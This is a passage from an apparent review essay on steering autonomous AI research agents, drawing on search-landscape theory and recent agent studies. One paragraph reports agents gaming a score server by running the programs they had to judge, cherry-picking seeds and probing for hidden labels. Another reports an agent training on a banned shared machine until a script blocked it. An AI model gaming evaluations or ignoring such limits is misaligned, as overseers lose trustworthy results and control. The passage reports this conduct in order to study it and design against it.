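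This is one run of one agent on one problem, and nobody knows how much a second run would differ. Literature access, permission to change code and the new citation rule all began at the same time, so the study can't show which of them ended the plateau. The permission may not have been new, since the paper lists code editing among the first phase's tools and two of the first 42 hypotheses changed code. An explicit invitation may have mattered more than the permission itself. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge the confound, but elsewhere they call the range of available actions the single most important lever on productivity, which this run can't establish.

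### How much the rule explains

Safdar and Saadeldin argue that most of the agent's caution came from its workflow. Testing one change and keeping it only if the score rises is greedy hill-climbing, whoever does it. The loop had no way to develop two designs side by side, return to an earlier branch, or combine two ideas that had failed separately, which is what a searcher stuck at 010 needs to do. As evidence, they point out that the same agent's proposals changed sharply when its instructions changed. The agent had also written contingency plans for returning to an earlier branch, but the loop didn't support them.

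The argument is convincing about what the agent could build on, but weaker about what it chose to propose. A keep-or-revert rule lets an agent try something very different from its current design and discards it only if it fails. The separate instruction to change one variable at a time did more to make the steps smaller. Even when the brief invited boldness, the agent went back to small changes for several turns after any bold attempt failed. On ImageNet it tried five narrow variations on its best design, all of which failed, while repeatedly writing in its log that it should move to a different family of designs. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this remaining caution to the model. How they divide the blame between the model and the setup is a judgement, because they never ran the agent under another rule.

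The wording of the brief also affected what the agent tried. Early versions listed directions, including sparse attention and learning from a larger model, that the agent never took up on its own. The ImageNet brief listed five directions and also required bold ideas, and the agent tried versions of all five. The requirement broadened the search but did not make it very productive, as the agent accepted only two of its 18 ImageNet hypotheses, for a gain of 0.26 points.

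Agents at Nokia Bell Labs ignored suggestions in much the same way. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) asked agents to build a system that matches telecom fault reports to documents describing the same problem. Without a defined search space, the agents mostly tuned standard settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers exposed choices about document format and training data as variables, a single agent explored those too, but it mainly switched between the listed options instead of writing new code.

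The researchers also told some agents about three techniques in the best human-built system, including re-ranking the search results and combining several models, but no agent tried any of them. The best agent-built system put a correct document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 38.0% for the human-built one. Min and colleagues present this as an observation from one case, because there were only a few campaigns and several factors varied between them. But it suggests that an overseer who wants agents to consider a particular kind of solution should start a run from a working version of it, because mentioning it may have no effect.

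*AgentGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that searches over agents' starting conditions. The system repeatedly launches fresh agents, most of which receive a copy of an earlier agent's work to inspect and reuse. Across 16 data-science competitions, its solutions outranked an average of 71.1% of the human teams. A version in which every agent started from scratch reached 67.3% with its full budget, and a single long-lived agent with a comparable allowance of attempts reached 61.2%. Fresh starts appear to have helped at least as much as inherited work, though Tan and colleagues warn that their results do not isolate the causal effect of inheritance.

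### Nine agents, nine directions

A starting point can also be just a suggested topic. Wen and colleagues tested such suggestions in their weak-to-strong experiments, where a weak teacher model labels the training data for a stronger student. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher's score}}$$

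A method gets 0 if the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 if it matches a student trained on correct labels.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, worked in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and shared their findings and code. They had no prescribed workflow. Each submitted predictions to an outside server, which held the correct labels and returned a score.

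Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the people were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the test data became part of their search.

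Results on new data are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and the company's production training system, the gain was no larger than the noise. The agents had found methods that worked beyond the original data, but their performance depended heavily on the task and the model.

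The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They suggested that one agent use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and that another think about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine received no directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions, though they still scored almost three times the human result.

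More detailed guidance produced worse results during development. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, progress was much slower, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. A fixed sequence of steps also did worse than no prescribed workflow, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had checked the underlying assumption with little effort. These findings come from development logs and have not been tested at full scale.

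A larger follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found no benefit from human directions. Agents trained small models to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Thirty runs started from ideas written by experienced safety researchers, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea did not help either.

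The second result rests on far more runs than the first, because the first study compared one team with another. But the two studies also differed in the kind of help they gave. Chen and colleagues supplied a specific idea that the agent had to implement first, and agents in both groups could read the same literature survey. The problems may also differ in shape. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods belonged to one family, yet scores kept rising, as one would expect if most starting points led to the same good peak. Distinct starting points protect against choosing a poor basin, so they help less when one large basin contains most of the good solutions. An overseer can use the test of several independent runs, described in the previous section, to help judge which situation she faces.

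The agents in the first study also gamed the score. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher. On coding, agents ran the programs whose correctness they were supposed to predict. Some tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Others extracted hidden labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of this, and agents found new tricks after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

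### Who should move first

In both Anthropic studies, any human direction came before the agents' work. In *When Should AI Follow?*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) use a computer simulation to study when that order is best. They question the common practice of having AI generate many options and a person then choose among them.

In the model, a task is a chain of decisions, each either adequate (1) or inadequate (0), and the payoff is the share of ones. A searcher's next decision is adequate if the weighted average of its last K outcomes is at least 0.5, and inadequate otherwise. The simulated person gives recent outcomes more weight, while the simulated AI weights all K equally. The second searcher inherits some of the first searcher's outcomes as its history.

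Suppose the simulated AI looks back over four outcomes and inherits 1, 1, 0, 1. The average is 0.75, so the next outcome is 1, and the average never falls below 0.75. If it inherits 0, 0, 0, 1, the average is 0.25 and every later outcome is 0. An AI that ignored the history and tossed a coin would get about half of its decisions right, which is worse than the simulated AI does in the first case but better than it does in the second.

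| Order of work | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Person and AI work separately | Best when the AI's task has about five times as many decisions and the person's depend on few earlier ones |
| AI first, then person | Gains shrink as the person inherits more of the AI's outcomes, especially when the AI's task is much longer |
| Capable person first, then AI | Highest joint payoff, when the AI inherits many outcomes; the advantage fades as the AI's task lengthens |
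| Weak person first, then AI | An AI that decides at random does modestly better than one that preserves the history |

Sen and Jakkaraju stress that their model is not a standard NK model. K is the length of a searcher's memory, decisions don't interact in the payoff, and there is only one peak. They also accept that the benefit of following a capable person comes largely from the averaging rule. It is also doubtful that a language-model agent resembles their simulated AI. The vision-transformer agent kept proposing changes close to its latest success, which looks more like the simulated person.

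A test of the idea on real data compared models that predicted how share prices responded to 33,860 mergers and acquisitions. Models built from variables an expert had chosen beat those from a broad machine search in nine of ten comparisons, but only three of the differences were statistically significant. A statistical filter stood in for the managers who would choose among the machine's results. No model did better than predicting the past average.

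This is weak support for a general rule that people should go first, and the 30 runs that gained nothing from expert ideas are evidence against it. But the agents in those runs could abandon the expert's idea after a fair trial, while the simulated AI cannot reject what it inherits. The model is more useful as a warning about agents that faithfully refine a poor start. An overseer can guard against that by explicitly allowing the agent to leave its starting point.

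### Writing the brief

The following procedure is an inference from these studies, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. State the goal separately from the score. For a training script, the goal might be a design that still works in a much larger model, while the score is validation loss after five minutes. Chen and colleagues described each fault as a behaviour to correct, then listed the benchmarks and the model's current result on each. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so an agent that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero instead of 45%.

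2. List the constraints, and enforce them in software where possible. They should cover the scoring code, the evaluation data, the computing budget and any limit on model size. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent tried to train on a shared login machine despite a ban, until they added a script that blocked it. For settings carried over from earlier work, note the dataset and model size on which they were tested, and ask the agent to check them again when either changes.

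3. Say what kinds of change the agent may make. If it may rewrite code or change several interacting choices together, the brief should say so explicitly. Any list of options should come with an invitation to go beyond it. It is probably better to leave the order of work to the agent, though a required record of each attempt is useful.

4. Prepare several distinct starting points. They should differ in choices likely to affect many others, such as the backbone in Li's collision-detection experiments, and at least one should be a working example of an approach the agent is unlikely to try unprompted. Give each a short run of its own, and leave one run free to choose its direction. If they all arrive at similar solutions with similar scores, there is less reason to keep paying for separate starts.

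5. Keep one measure from the agent. Chen and colleagues told their agents that a hidden benchmark existed but not which one, and stored its data under a user account that the agents couldn't read. The measure should come from a different dataset, because some of the shortcuts in Wen and colleagues' study also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data. If the overseer uses the hidden measure to choose a winner, she needs another test to confirm the choice. Chen and colleagues used a separate audit, in which an AI model invented new conversations to provoke the fault.

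## Choosing how far the next attempt should move

During a run, the agent has to decide how many choices each attempt should change. A small step keeps most of what works, but it cannot leave a local peak. A blind long jump, which resets many choices at random, can land anywhere but keeps almost nothing. The agent can also make a more informed jump, either by recombining parts of solutions that have done well or by using a rough model of which choices matter and which belong together.

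### Small steps and changing conditions

Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* follows a population of organisations that adapt locally while selection removes the weaker ones. When the landscape has several peaks, the organisations' starting forms have a lasting effect on the forms they later take, just as the starting point determines which peak a searcher reaches in the three-choice training script.

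Levinthal also changed the environment. Organisations with loosely coupled attributes (low K) could adjust by local adaptation, but those with tightly coupled attributes failed at high rates. Survival in the tightly coupled group was strongly associated with a successful "reorientation", a change of form too large to make through local adaptation.

The script shows why a drop in performance may not free a stuck searcher. Suppose new hardware lowers the score of 010 from 0.55 to 0.49. The best neighbour scores only 0.48, so still no single change helps a searcher at 010. To reach 111, it must change the optimizer and the warm-up together.

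However, survival is an imperfect test of a search strategy. Levinthal and Posen (2007), in *Myopia of Selection*, found that strategies with equally good long-run results can survive at different rates, because selection acts on current performance. An overseer who cancels bold runs because of low early scores could similarly lose some that would have done well later.

### Why blind jumps slow down

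Suppose each attempt differs so much from the others that its score is unrelated to theirs. After n attempts, the next score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it beats the current best with probability 1/(n + 1). Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, counting the first attempt as one:

$$H_n = 1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$$

A hundred attempts give about 5.2 successive records, and a thousand give only about 7.5. At five minutes each, the first hundred take a little over eight hours, and the other 900 take 75 hours to add 2.3 records. After n attempts, the chance that none of the next m sets a record is n/(n + m), so after 100 attempts there is an even chance that another 100 will set no record. These results hold for a landscape of any shape, provided the scores are unrelated and never tie.

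Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, derived a similar rule by arguing that each improvement lands, on average, halfway between the current solution and the top of the ranking. That leaves half as many better solutions, so the wait for the next one doubles. Their rule therefore predicts one improvement for every doubling of the number of attempts, whereas the record calculation gives about 0.69. Their figure is higher because using the average position doesn't account for the extremely long waits that follow improvements very close to the top. In simulations of the travelling salesman problem, a search for the shortest tour of 100 cities, they measured about 0.8. They noted that their rule gives a slight overestimate and resembles a known result in the theory of records.

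Random jumps also do worse as the number of choices grows. Kauffman and Levin evolved simulated gene networks towards a target pattern of activity, rewiring half the connections in each new attempt. After 100 generations, the best networks matched 88% of the target with 20 genes, 77% with 50 and 67% with 100. An average network matches about half. A score that averages many random parts is rarely far from the mean, so random jumps probably also do worse on a training script with dozens of settings.

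### Shorter steps as the score rises

The NK model shows when a jump is still worth trying. Suppose the current solution is z standard deviations above the average height, and its height has a correlation of ρ with the next attempt's. The next attempt's height is then, on average, ρz standard deviations above the average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²) in the same units. The table gives the average gain per attempt, in standard deviations, for N = 20 and K = 1, assuming that heights follow a normal distribution and the searcher keeps only improvements.

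| Attempt | From an average solution | From 2 above average | From 3 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Two changes | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Five changes | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Entirely new random solution | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

From an average solution, a random draw gains more than twice as much as a single change. From a solution two standard deviations above average, a single change gains about ten times as much as a random draw. These figures describe typical solutions at those two levels of quality. At a local peak, by definition, no single change improves the solution, so any improvement requires at least two changes.

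In Kauffman and Levin's travelling salesman runs, exchanging two cities at a time brought rapid gains that soon stopped. Making two or three exchanges at once kept finding improvements for longer, but four did worse than three, and completely new tours did worse still. They suggested that the longer moves discard the information that the searcher has found a good hill. In a population that mixes step lengths, they expected long jumps to dominate early and local climbing to follow. After that, they expected long waits for a jump that lands on a better hill and starts a new climb.

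*Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas, 2026) used a language model to choose the step length. The searcher flips exactly k of 50 binary choices at random and keeps the result if it is no worse. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, was given a summary of earlier runs and wrote a short program that predicts the effect of each k at each score. The searcher then uses whichever k the program rates best.

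They tested it on 15 NK landscapes with K = 2, doing 100 runs of 10,000 attempts on each. Heights here are sums of the 50 contributions instead of averages.

| Step length | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the written program | 36.94 |
| Always five choices | 36.32 |
| Random each time | 36.31 |
| Always one choice | 35.21 |

The program came first on every landscape, although it used data from only one of them. It also came first at K = 3 and K = 4 without any rewriting.

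The data behind the program follow the pattern in the calculation above. At scores between 20 and 25, flipping 25 choices improved the score 87% of the time, and flipping one improved it 51% of the time. At scores between 30 and 32, flipping one choice worked 17% of the time and flipping five worked 7%. At scores between 34 and 36, flipping one choice almost never worked (0.2%), while flipping two worked 3.3% of the time, presumably because searchers at those scores had already made the single changes that helped.

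The result is only partly due to the language model, because the prompt contained these success rates and stated that large steps help at low scores and small ones at high scores. The model mainly had to turn a measured pattern into code. The improvement over a constant step length of five was also under 2%. For an overseer without such data, it may be more useful to know that a random step length did about as well as the best fixed one, and clearly better than always changing one thing.

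Some automatic rules shorten the step after failures, which is the wrong response at a local peak. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas also used a test function with a trap that a searcher can leave only by flipping the right two choices out of 50. Searches using rules that shrink the step never escaped in 100 runs, because they ended up flipping one choice at a time. The written program escaped every time, after 1,342 attempts on average. When escape required flipping the right four choices, one combination in about 230,000, the program never escaped within 50,000 attempts. A stuck agent therefore has to lengthen its steps, but it should do so gradually, because each extra change multiplies the number of possible combinations.

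### Recombining what already works

Recombination can move a long way while using only settings that have done well in some earlier run. In the three-choice example, suppose one run has stopped at 010 and another has reached 101. Combining the first run's larger batch with the second run's new optimizer and longer warm-up gives 111, which scores 0.83. But combining the first run's old optimizer and larger batch with the second run's longer warm-up gives 011, which scores 0.48, less than either parent.

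The successful combination kept the optimizer and its warm-up together. In the NK model, a choice's contribution is guaranteed to survive recombination only if the choice and all K of its partners come from the same parent. If the parents differ in every choice and a coin toss decides which parent supplies each one, the chance of this is 2^−K, which is one half at K = 1 and one in 512 at K = 9. An agent should therefore combine whole working parts, such as an optimizer with its schedule, instead of mixing individual settings.

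The immune system first assembles an antibody gene from ready-made segments, then refines the antibody through small mutations. Kauffman and Levin cite data in which about six to eight of these mutations accompany a rise in binding strength from around 5 × 10⁴ to 5 × 10⁷.

### Jumps guided by a map

In 2000 Giovanni Gavetti and Levinthal gave simulated firms a simplified mental model of their landscape. The model covers only some of the choices, and rates each combination of them by its average height across all settings of the others. A firm picks the combination with the highest rating and then improves on it by local search. Even a crude model helped, largely because the firm started its local search in a better basin.

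A map of the training script that leaves out batch size shows how this works. Each figure averages the scores for the smaller and larger batch:

| | Short warm-up | Longer warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimizer | 0.485 | 0.49 |
| New optimizer | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The new optimizer with the longer warm-up looks best on the map, and testing both batch sizes with that combination leads to 111. A map that left out the optimizer or the warm-up instead of batch size would also lead there. But on a map showing only batch size, the larger batch would look better, and a searcher who made that change to the unmodified script would land on 010, the local peak. So a map can leave out a lot and still help, as long as it shows enough of the interaction that creates the trap.

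Real inventors seem to benefit from maps in a similar way. Fleming and Sorenson returned to US patents in 2004 and argued that science guides inventors towards useful combinations and away from fruitless ones. They took references to scientific literature as a sign that an inventor had drawn on science, and found that science helped most when the components were highly interdependent. People can also build a map as they search. In *Searching far away from the lamp-post*, Vuculescu (2017) gave people a combinatorial problem in the laboratory and found that they made moves based on a model of the problem as they learned its structure. Neither local search nor random jumping would explain these moves.

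A language model's training should supply something like this map, at least where people have written about the problem. Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas tested their method on LeadingOnes, a textbook function whose score is the number of ones before the first zero. Given the function's mathematical description and some sample data, the language model wrote a program that needed 1,045 steps on average, compared with 983 for the best possible policy and 1,256 for the best conventional rule. On the NK landscape, training could not replace measurement, which is unsurprising because the heights are random and no text could describe them. Without the table of success rates, the program's ranking of step lengths had a correlation of −0.14 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.55 when the model had the table.

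Most research problems lie between these two cases. An agent tuning an ordinary transformer can draw on thousands of papers, while the agent that Safdar and Saadeldin restricted to attention between channels had much less published work to guide it. The published record is also most detailed where many people have already searched, so an agent that relies on it will probably return to familiar ideas. The undirected agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment soon converged on a few approaches, which is consistent with this, although sharing their findings may also have drawn them together.

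### How people choose the distance

Billinger, Stieglitz and Schumacher (2014), in *Search on Rugged Landscapes*, asked people to search NK landscapes in a laboratory. The experiment varied task complexity, which in the model means how much the choices interact, and tracked how far each attempt moved from the participant's current solution. People searched close to their current solution after a success and gradually tried more distant combinations after failures.

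Complexity affected how far people moved only by changing the pattern of successes and failures they met. A person who has a run of bad luck on a smooth landscape will therefore start to move away, just like someone stuck on a rugged one. The participants also gave up on local improvement too early, whereas March expected organisations to spend too much effort on refinement. An overseer therefore can't assume that every searcher needs to be pushed to search farther away.

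It is easy to abandon a solution too soon. Suppose two of 20 possible single changes would improve the solution, and a searcher tries the 20 changes in random order. Her first five attempts will all fail 55% of the time. She would need to try 14 changes to have at least a 90% chance of finding an improvement.

Appraisal by a superior can also lead people to search longer and more distantly, even when it contains no new information about the task. Richter, Janjic and colleagues (2023) found this in four laboratory studies with 444 people on a complex search task, reported in *Managing exploration in organizations*. Appraisal by peers or subordinates had no such effect. Richter and colleagues think people were trying to show effort, which is a poor reason to make a bigger change. Nobody has shown that AI agents respond this way, but an overseer who praises boldness should check whether the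 bigger changes she gets are also better ideas.

### Letting an agent set its own distance

In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026) used one agent to choose a search strategy and another to choose the next attempt. The first assigned percentages to four aims: staying near the best settings so far, sampling unexplored regions, spreading attempts evenly, and learning how settings relate to scores. The second proposed settings to match those percentages. Both used Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model. Almasi and colleagues compared this pair with a single agent that did both jobs in one prompt, and with standard statistical methods, on three tasks with 30 evaluations each.

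The pair was steadier than the single agent, competitive with the statistical methods at tuning hyperparameters, and close to them on a robot-pushing task. The statistical methods did clearly better on a smooth mathematical function with a long, narrow valley. There the strategy agent began by refining, then moved towards exploration because it mistook slow but correct progress for stagnation. This resembles the early departures in the human experiment. Almasi and colleagues attribute the single agent's instability to overload, but the pair also had explicit definitions of the four aims and an extra call to the model for each attempt, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, an overseer can use the percentages to see the agent turning away from refinement before it spends much of the budget.

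Human designers have not found a reliable general strategy either. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 fixed search strategies at equal budgets and found none that was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems.

*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets a coding agent run the whole search. The agent can look up every past idea and result in a database, run its own experiments, and decide what to submit for scoring. In one task, it cut a program's running time on a simulated processor to 960 cycles, compared with 1,098 for the best rival using the same model and budget. Its programs would have come first in seven past programming contests. Most of the main results are from single runs, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated nine tasks, and AgentDiscover had the better average on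 all nine.

This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that agents choose distances well, because AgentDiscover's agent can also test ideas before submitting them and write its own tools, which a model inside a fixed search program usually can't. CORAL, another system in which agents direct the search, beat the fixed strategies in all five contests where Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared them. But it lost to one of its less autonomous rivals on the processor task, so autonomy alone did not guarantee a better search.

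The agents' database queries show how they weighed staying close to earlier attempts against moving further away. Their most common query listed each idea with its best score and the number of times they had tried it. Sorting the list by number of attempts shows the neglected ideas, and sorting it by score shows the strongest. On a data-transfer problem where every top solution belonged to the same family, an agent checked how good the best solution outside that family was before deciding whether to try another kind.

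In a different run, a query showed that recommendations from several sessions included kinds of algorithm that no agent then tried. Knowing about an alternative was evidently not enough to make the agents test it. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also argue that an agent becomes anchored to its own earlier reasoning. This anchoring develops during the run, so it would add to any pull towards ideas familiar from training. To counter the anchoring, they start fresh sessions that drop the agent's context (the text it has built up while working) but keep the database of past attempts.

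### A rule for reserving distant attempts

No study has established the right share of distant attempts for a research agent. The following rule is an inference from the calculations and experiments above, and its percentages are starting values to adjust.

| State of the run | Share for larger moves | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 attempts, from an untuned start | Half | Complete designs that differ in the choices most likely to matter |
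| Small changes still bring gains, even slowly | One in ten | Recombinations, and jumps with a stated reason |
| The agent has tried most plausible single changes without success | Half | Pairs of changes that may interact, then larger sets |
| A larger move has succeeded | Back to one in ten | Refinements of the new solution |

The first row uses unrelated attempts early, when they produce the most records. Ten such attempts give an expected 2.9 records, and the next ten add only 0.7. The later reserve of one in ten attempts sacrifices little. In Karpathy's longer run, 20 of 700 changes helped, so giving up 70 of those attempts would have lost about two improvements on average. The reserve is worthwhile if it finds one change worth more than two typical small ones.

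The overseer should raise the share only after a long series of failures. At the success rate of that run, an agent has more than a one in three chance of making 35 attempts in a row without an improvement by chance alone. The probability falls to roughly one in twenty only after about 100 attempts. If the problem has a short list of possible changes, she can instead count how many the agent has tried.

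The more rugged the landscape, the fewer changes count as a larger move. A practical threshold is the number of random changes that removes half of a solution's advantage. The neighbour test described earlier can estimate this number. For N = 20, it is about six at K = 1 and one at K = 9. On the more rugged landscape, random jumps of any size preserve little of that advantage, so the reserve should go to recombination and to ideas backed by a map. On a smooth landscape where independent runs reach the same result, she can cut the reserve to one in twenty.

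The agent can choose which larger moves to make, but the overseer should measure their size from the edits, because a proposal described as a new architecture may change only one layer, and a routine-looking configuration update may change a dozen interacting settings. She should also ask the agent which choices it expects to work together. If the attempt fails, she can then check whether the agent changed those choices together before the agent rules out the idea.

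## Deciding when to persist, change direction or restart

An agent that chooses sensible step sizes can still abandon a research direction too early or stay with it too long. Persistence means continuing in one direction despite little or no sign of progress. The overseer can ask the agent to persist, let it change direction, or restart with a fresh agent, which may begin from nothing or from the best solution so far. A string of failures is not enough to decide between these options, because both a bad direction and a good one that needs more work can produce it.

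### Two traps

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The myopia of learning*, explained how organisations fall into each error. In the success trap, growing skill at one activity crowds out the others, which is the drift towards exploitation that March had described in 1991. In the failure trap, a new idea fails, its replacement fails too, and the organisation keeps changing without getting good at anything.

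Three conditions contribute to the failure trap. Most new ideas are bad, and even a good one usually performs poorly until people have some experience with it. Organisations also lower their targets after failure more slowly than they raise them after success, so they judge each new idea against a standard it can't yet meet. An exceptionally good idea or a quick cut in the target can end the cycle. Escaping the success trap requires a sharp rise in the target or exaggerated reports of what exploration will bring.

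In a research loop that keeps only improvements, the target is the best score so far, so it never falls. The agent may then drop one new idea after another, or retreat to its most refined design, as Safdar and Saadeldin's vision-transformer agent did on ImageNet. Applying the two traps to agents is an inference, but it suggests a remedy that takes little effort. For a limited period, the overseer can have the agent compare a new direction with its own earlier results instead of the best score so far.

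*Great Vessels Take a Long Time to Mature*, which also uses a simulated organisation, proposes that success can do more harm when it comes early, because skill at exploring takes a long time to develop. This applies less directly to an agent whose model is fixed during the run, although the text the agent accumulates still affects what it proposes next.

### How early bad luck ends a search

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) identified a bias that arises even when a searcher learns sensibly from results. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on a stove again, even a cold one.

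A searcher returns to options that did well and avoids those that did badly. It therefore finds out when a mediocre option did well at first by luck, but not when a good option did badly at first by luck, because it has stopped trying that option. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to searchers that try the poor-looking option less often instead of dropping it.

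Suppose a new direction is better than the current one by half the standard deviation of a single test. One test will make it look worse 31% of the time, and an agent that then drops it will never correct the mistake. If the agent commits to four tests and judges their average, the chance of this mistake falls to 16%, and with nine tests to about 7%.

A good idea can score badly at first because of random variation, a bug or a badly chosen learning rate. Rerunning the same version with new random seeds won't reveal a bug or a bad learning rate, so the agent needs to try a different implementation before it judges the idea.

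Studies of people provide similar evidence. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, reports that finance researchers found that executives who had earlier worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks held less debt and invested less. The executives were not randomly assigned to those firms, so other differences between them may contribute to the result. An agent's log of failed attempts could similarly discourage later attempts because of one poor result.

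Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when a searcher learns more slowly, less precisely, or with a less reliable memory. But such a searcher also stays longer with options that really are poor.

*Cautious Exploitation* examines when that price is worth paying. It uses a computer simulation of a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a searcher repeatedly chooses among many options whose payoffs vary from one try to the next. After each result, the searcher's belief about an option moves part of the way towards what just happened. A simple version of the rule is

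$$b_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,b_{\text{old}} + a\,r$$

where r is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, and a is the speed of learning. Suppose the searcher rates its current direction at 0.8 and the next best at 0.5. With a = 0.5, one failure lowers the rating to 0.4 and the searcher switches. With a = 0.1, it takes five failures in a row.

When results were noisy, the best policy in the simulation was to learn slowly and nearly always choose the option that currently looked best. The searcher still changed direction, but only after bad results had accumulated. This conclusion did not hold where one try shows how good an option is, as when Edison tested filaments for the light bulb. The main danger there is settling for the first satisfactory option, so the searcher needs to set aside some attempts for exploring.

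### Moderate obsession

A searcher may also persist because it has a hunch about where the good solutions are. In *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, Winter, Cattani and Dorsch (2007) simulated firms searching two-dimensional landscapes built with fractal geometry instead of the NK model. Each firm had a preferred direction that experience could not change. At each step, it moved to a nearby position, weighing the local payoff against its preference. On rugged landscapes, firms that gave their preference an intermediate weight did best.

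The three-choice training script roughly illustrates why moderation helps. Suppose a searcher gives a fixed bonus to any solution with the new optimizer. At 010, the local peak, adopting the new optimizer lowers the score by 0.19. A bonus above 0.19 therefore makes the searcher leave the peak, and its next step reaches 111, the best solution.

Now suppose the searcher wrongly prefers the old optimizer. At 111, going back to it lowers the score by 0.35, so a bonus above 0.35 would make the searcher leave the best solution for a worse one. A bonus between 0.19 and 0.35 therefore lets a searcher with the right preference cross the valley without making one with the wrong preference leave the best peak.

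Winter and colleagues write that what one person considers an insight may look to another like an irrational obsession, and that observers often can't tell which it is. They add that if only the best result in a population matters, it may be useful to have many searchers with different obsessions who pay little attention to local results. An overseer running several agents often cares only about the best result. With a single agent, she has more reason to limit how long it may follow a hunch.

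### Holding agents to their direction

Du and Chung tried a commitment rule on AI agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). Their system, Station, puts six agents in a shared environment where they choose their own questions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives one update and gives one response. The agents get no score, and Du and Chung worried that this would lead to what they call the streetlight effect, in which agents drift to easy questions and persuade themselves that these are important.

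Station has two mechanisms to counter it. One is a supervisor agent, which is not allowed to run experiments or suggest directions. After a settling-in period, each of the other agents writes a research proposal and commits to it for at least 60 ticks. If an agent then reports failures and asks to switch, the supervisor is instructed to refuse in almost every case and to tell the agent to fix its bugs or try another implementation.

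The other mechanism is a periodic review. Every 50 ticks, each agent has to assess its own work as if it were an outside expert, using GPT-5.5 whatever model it normally runs on. The system draws the questions at random from a pool. One set covers both of Levinthal and March's errors. The agent has to say whether it has been switching after a few unexplained failures or has locked itself into a futile method, and then give a policy on when to switch.

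Du and Chung took three research questions from recent conference papers, withheld the papers' findings and disabled web access. They divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered with supporting evidence. Station rediscovered 62.7% on average, and other agent systems between 14.4% and 20.6%. Those systems differed from Station in many ways, so the comparison provides little evidence about persistence.

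A more useful test removed both the supervisor and the periodic reviews for one of the three questions, whether a game-playing network forms internal plans. Average recovery over three runs per condition fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was largest for findings that required agents to build on an earlier result by altering the internal representations they had found and checking whether the network's behaviour changed.

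Du and Chung removed the two mechanisms together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The average project length fell from 67.0 ticks to 55.5, partly as a direct result of lifting the ban on switching. An average of 55.5 ticks also means that agents without a supervisor were not switching very often. After 71.7% of the 92 reviews, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing work, but there is no comparable figure for agents without reviews.

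One case suggests that the reviews caught a problem the supervisor could not. An agent had spent its time studying how the network represents fixed walls, which had little to do with planning. After a review pointed this out, the agent applied the same method to movable boxes, which brought it back to the main question. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent was following its proposal might have let the work on walls continue.

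Commitment also keeps agents working on poor directions. One of the original planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. Across the three questions, the agents recovered 61.2% of the original papers' findings in the first 100 ticks and only 1.5 percentage points more in the remaining 200. This measure ignores discoveries outside the original papers, but it gives no sign that persisting ever longer keeps helping.

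### Clearing the conversation and keeping the work

*Fork-and-Flush* tested agents on problems with a definite score. The eight independent agents that settled into five idea basins finished with scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and much of that gap remained even after they had used considerably more computing.

To find the basins, the researchers had a language model rewrite each submitted program as a plain description of its method. The model then compared the programs three at a time, judging which were most alike, and an algorithm arranged the programs on a map to match those judgments. Across five problems, the maps agreed with 85% of the judgments held back for testing, compared with 50% expected by chance.

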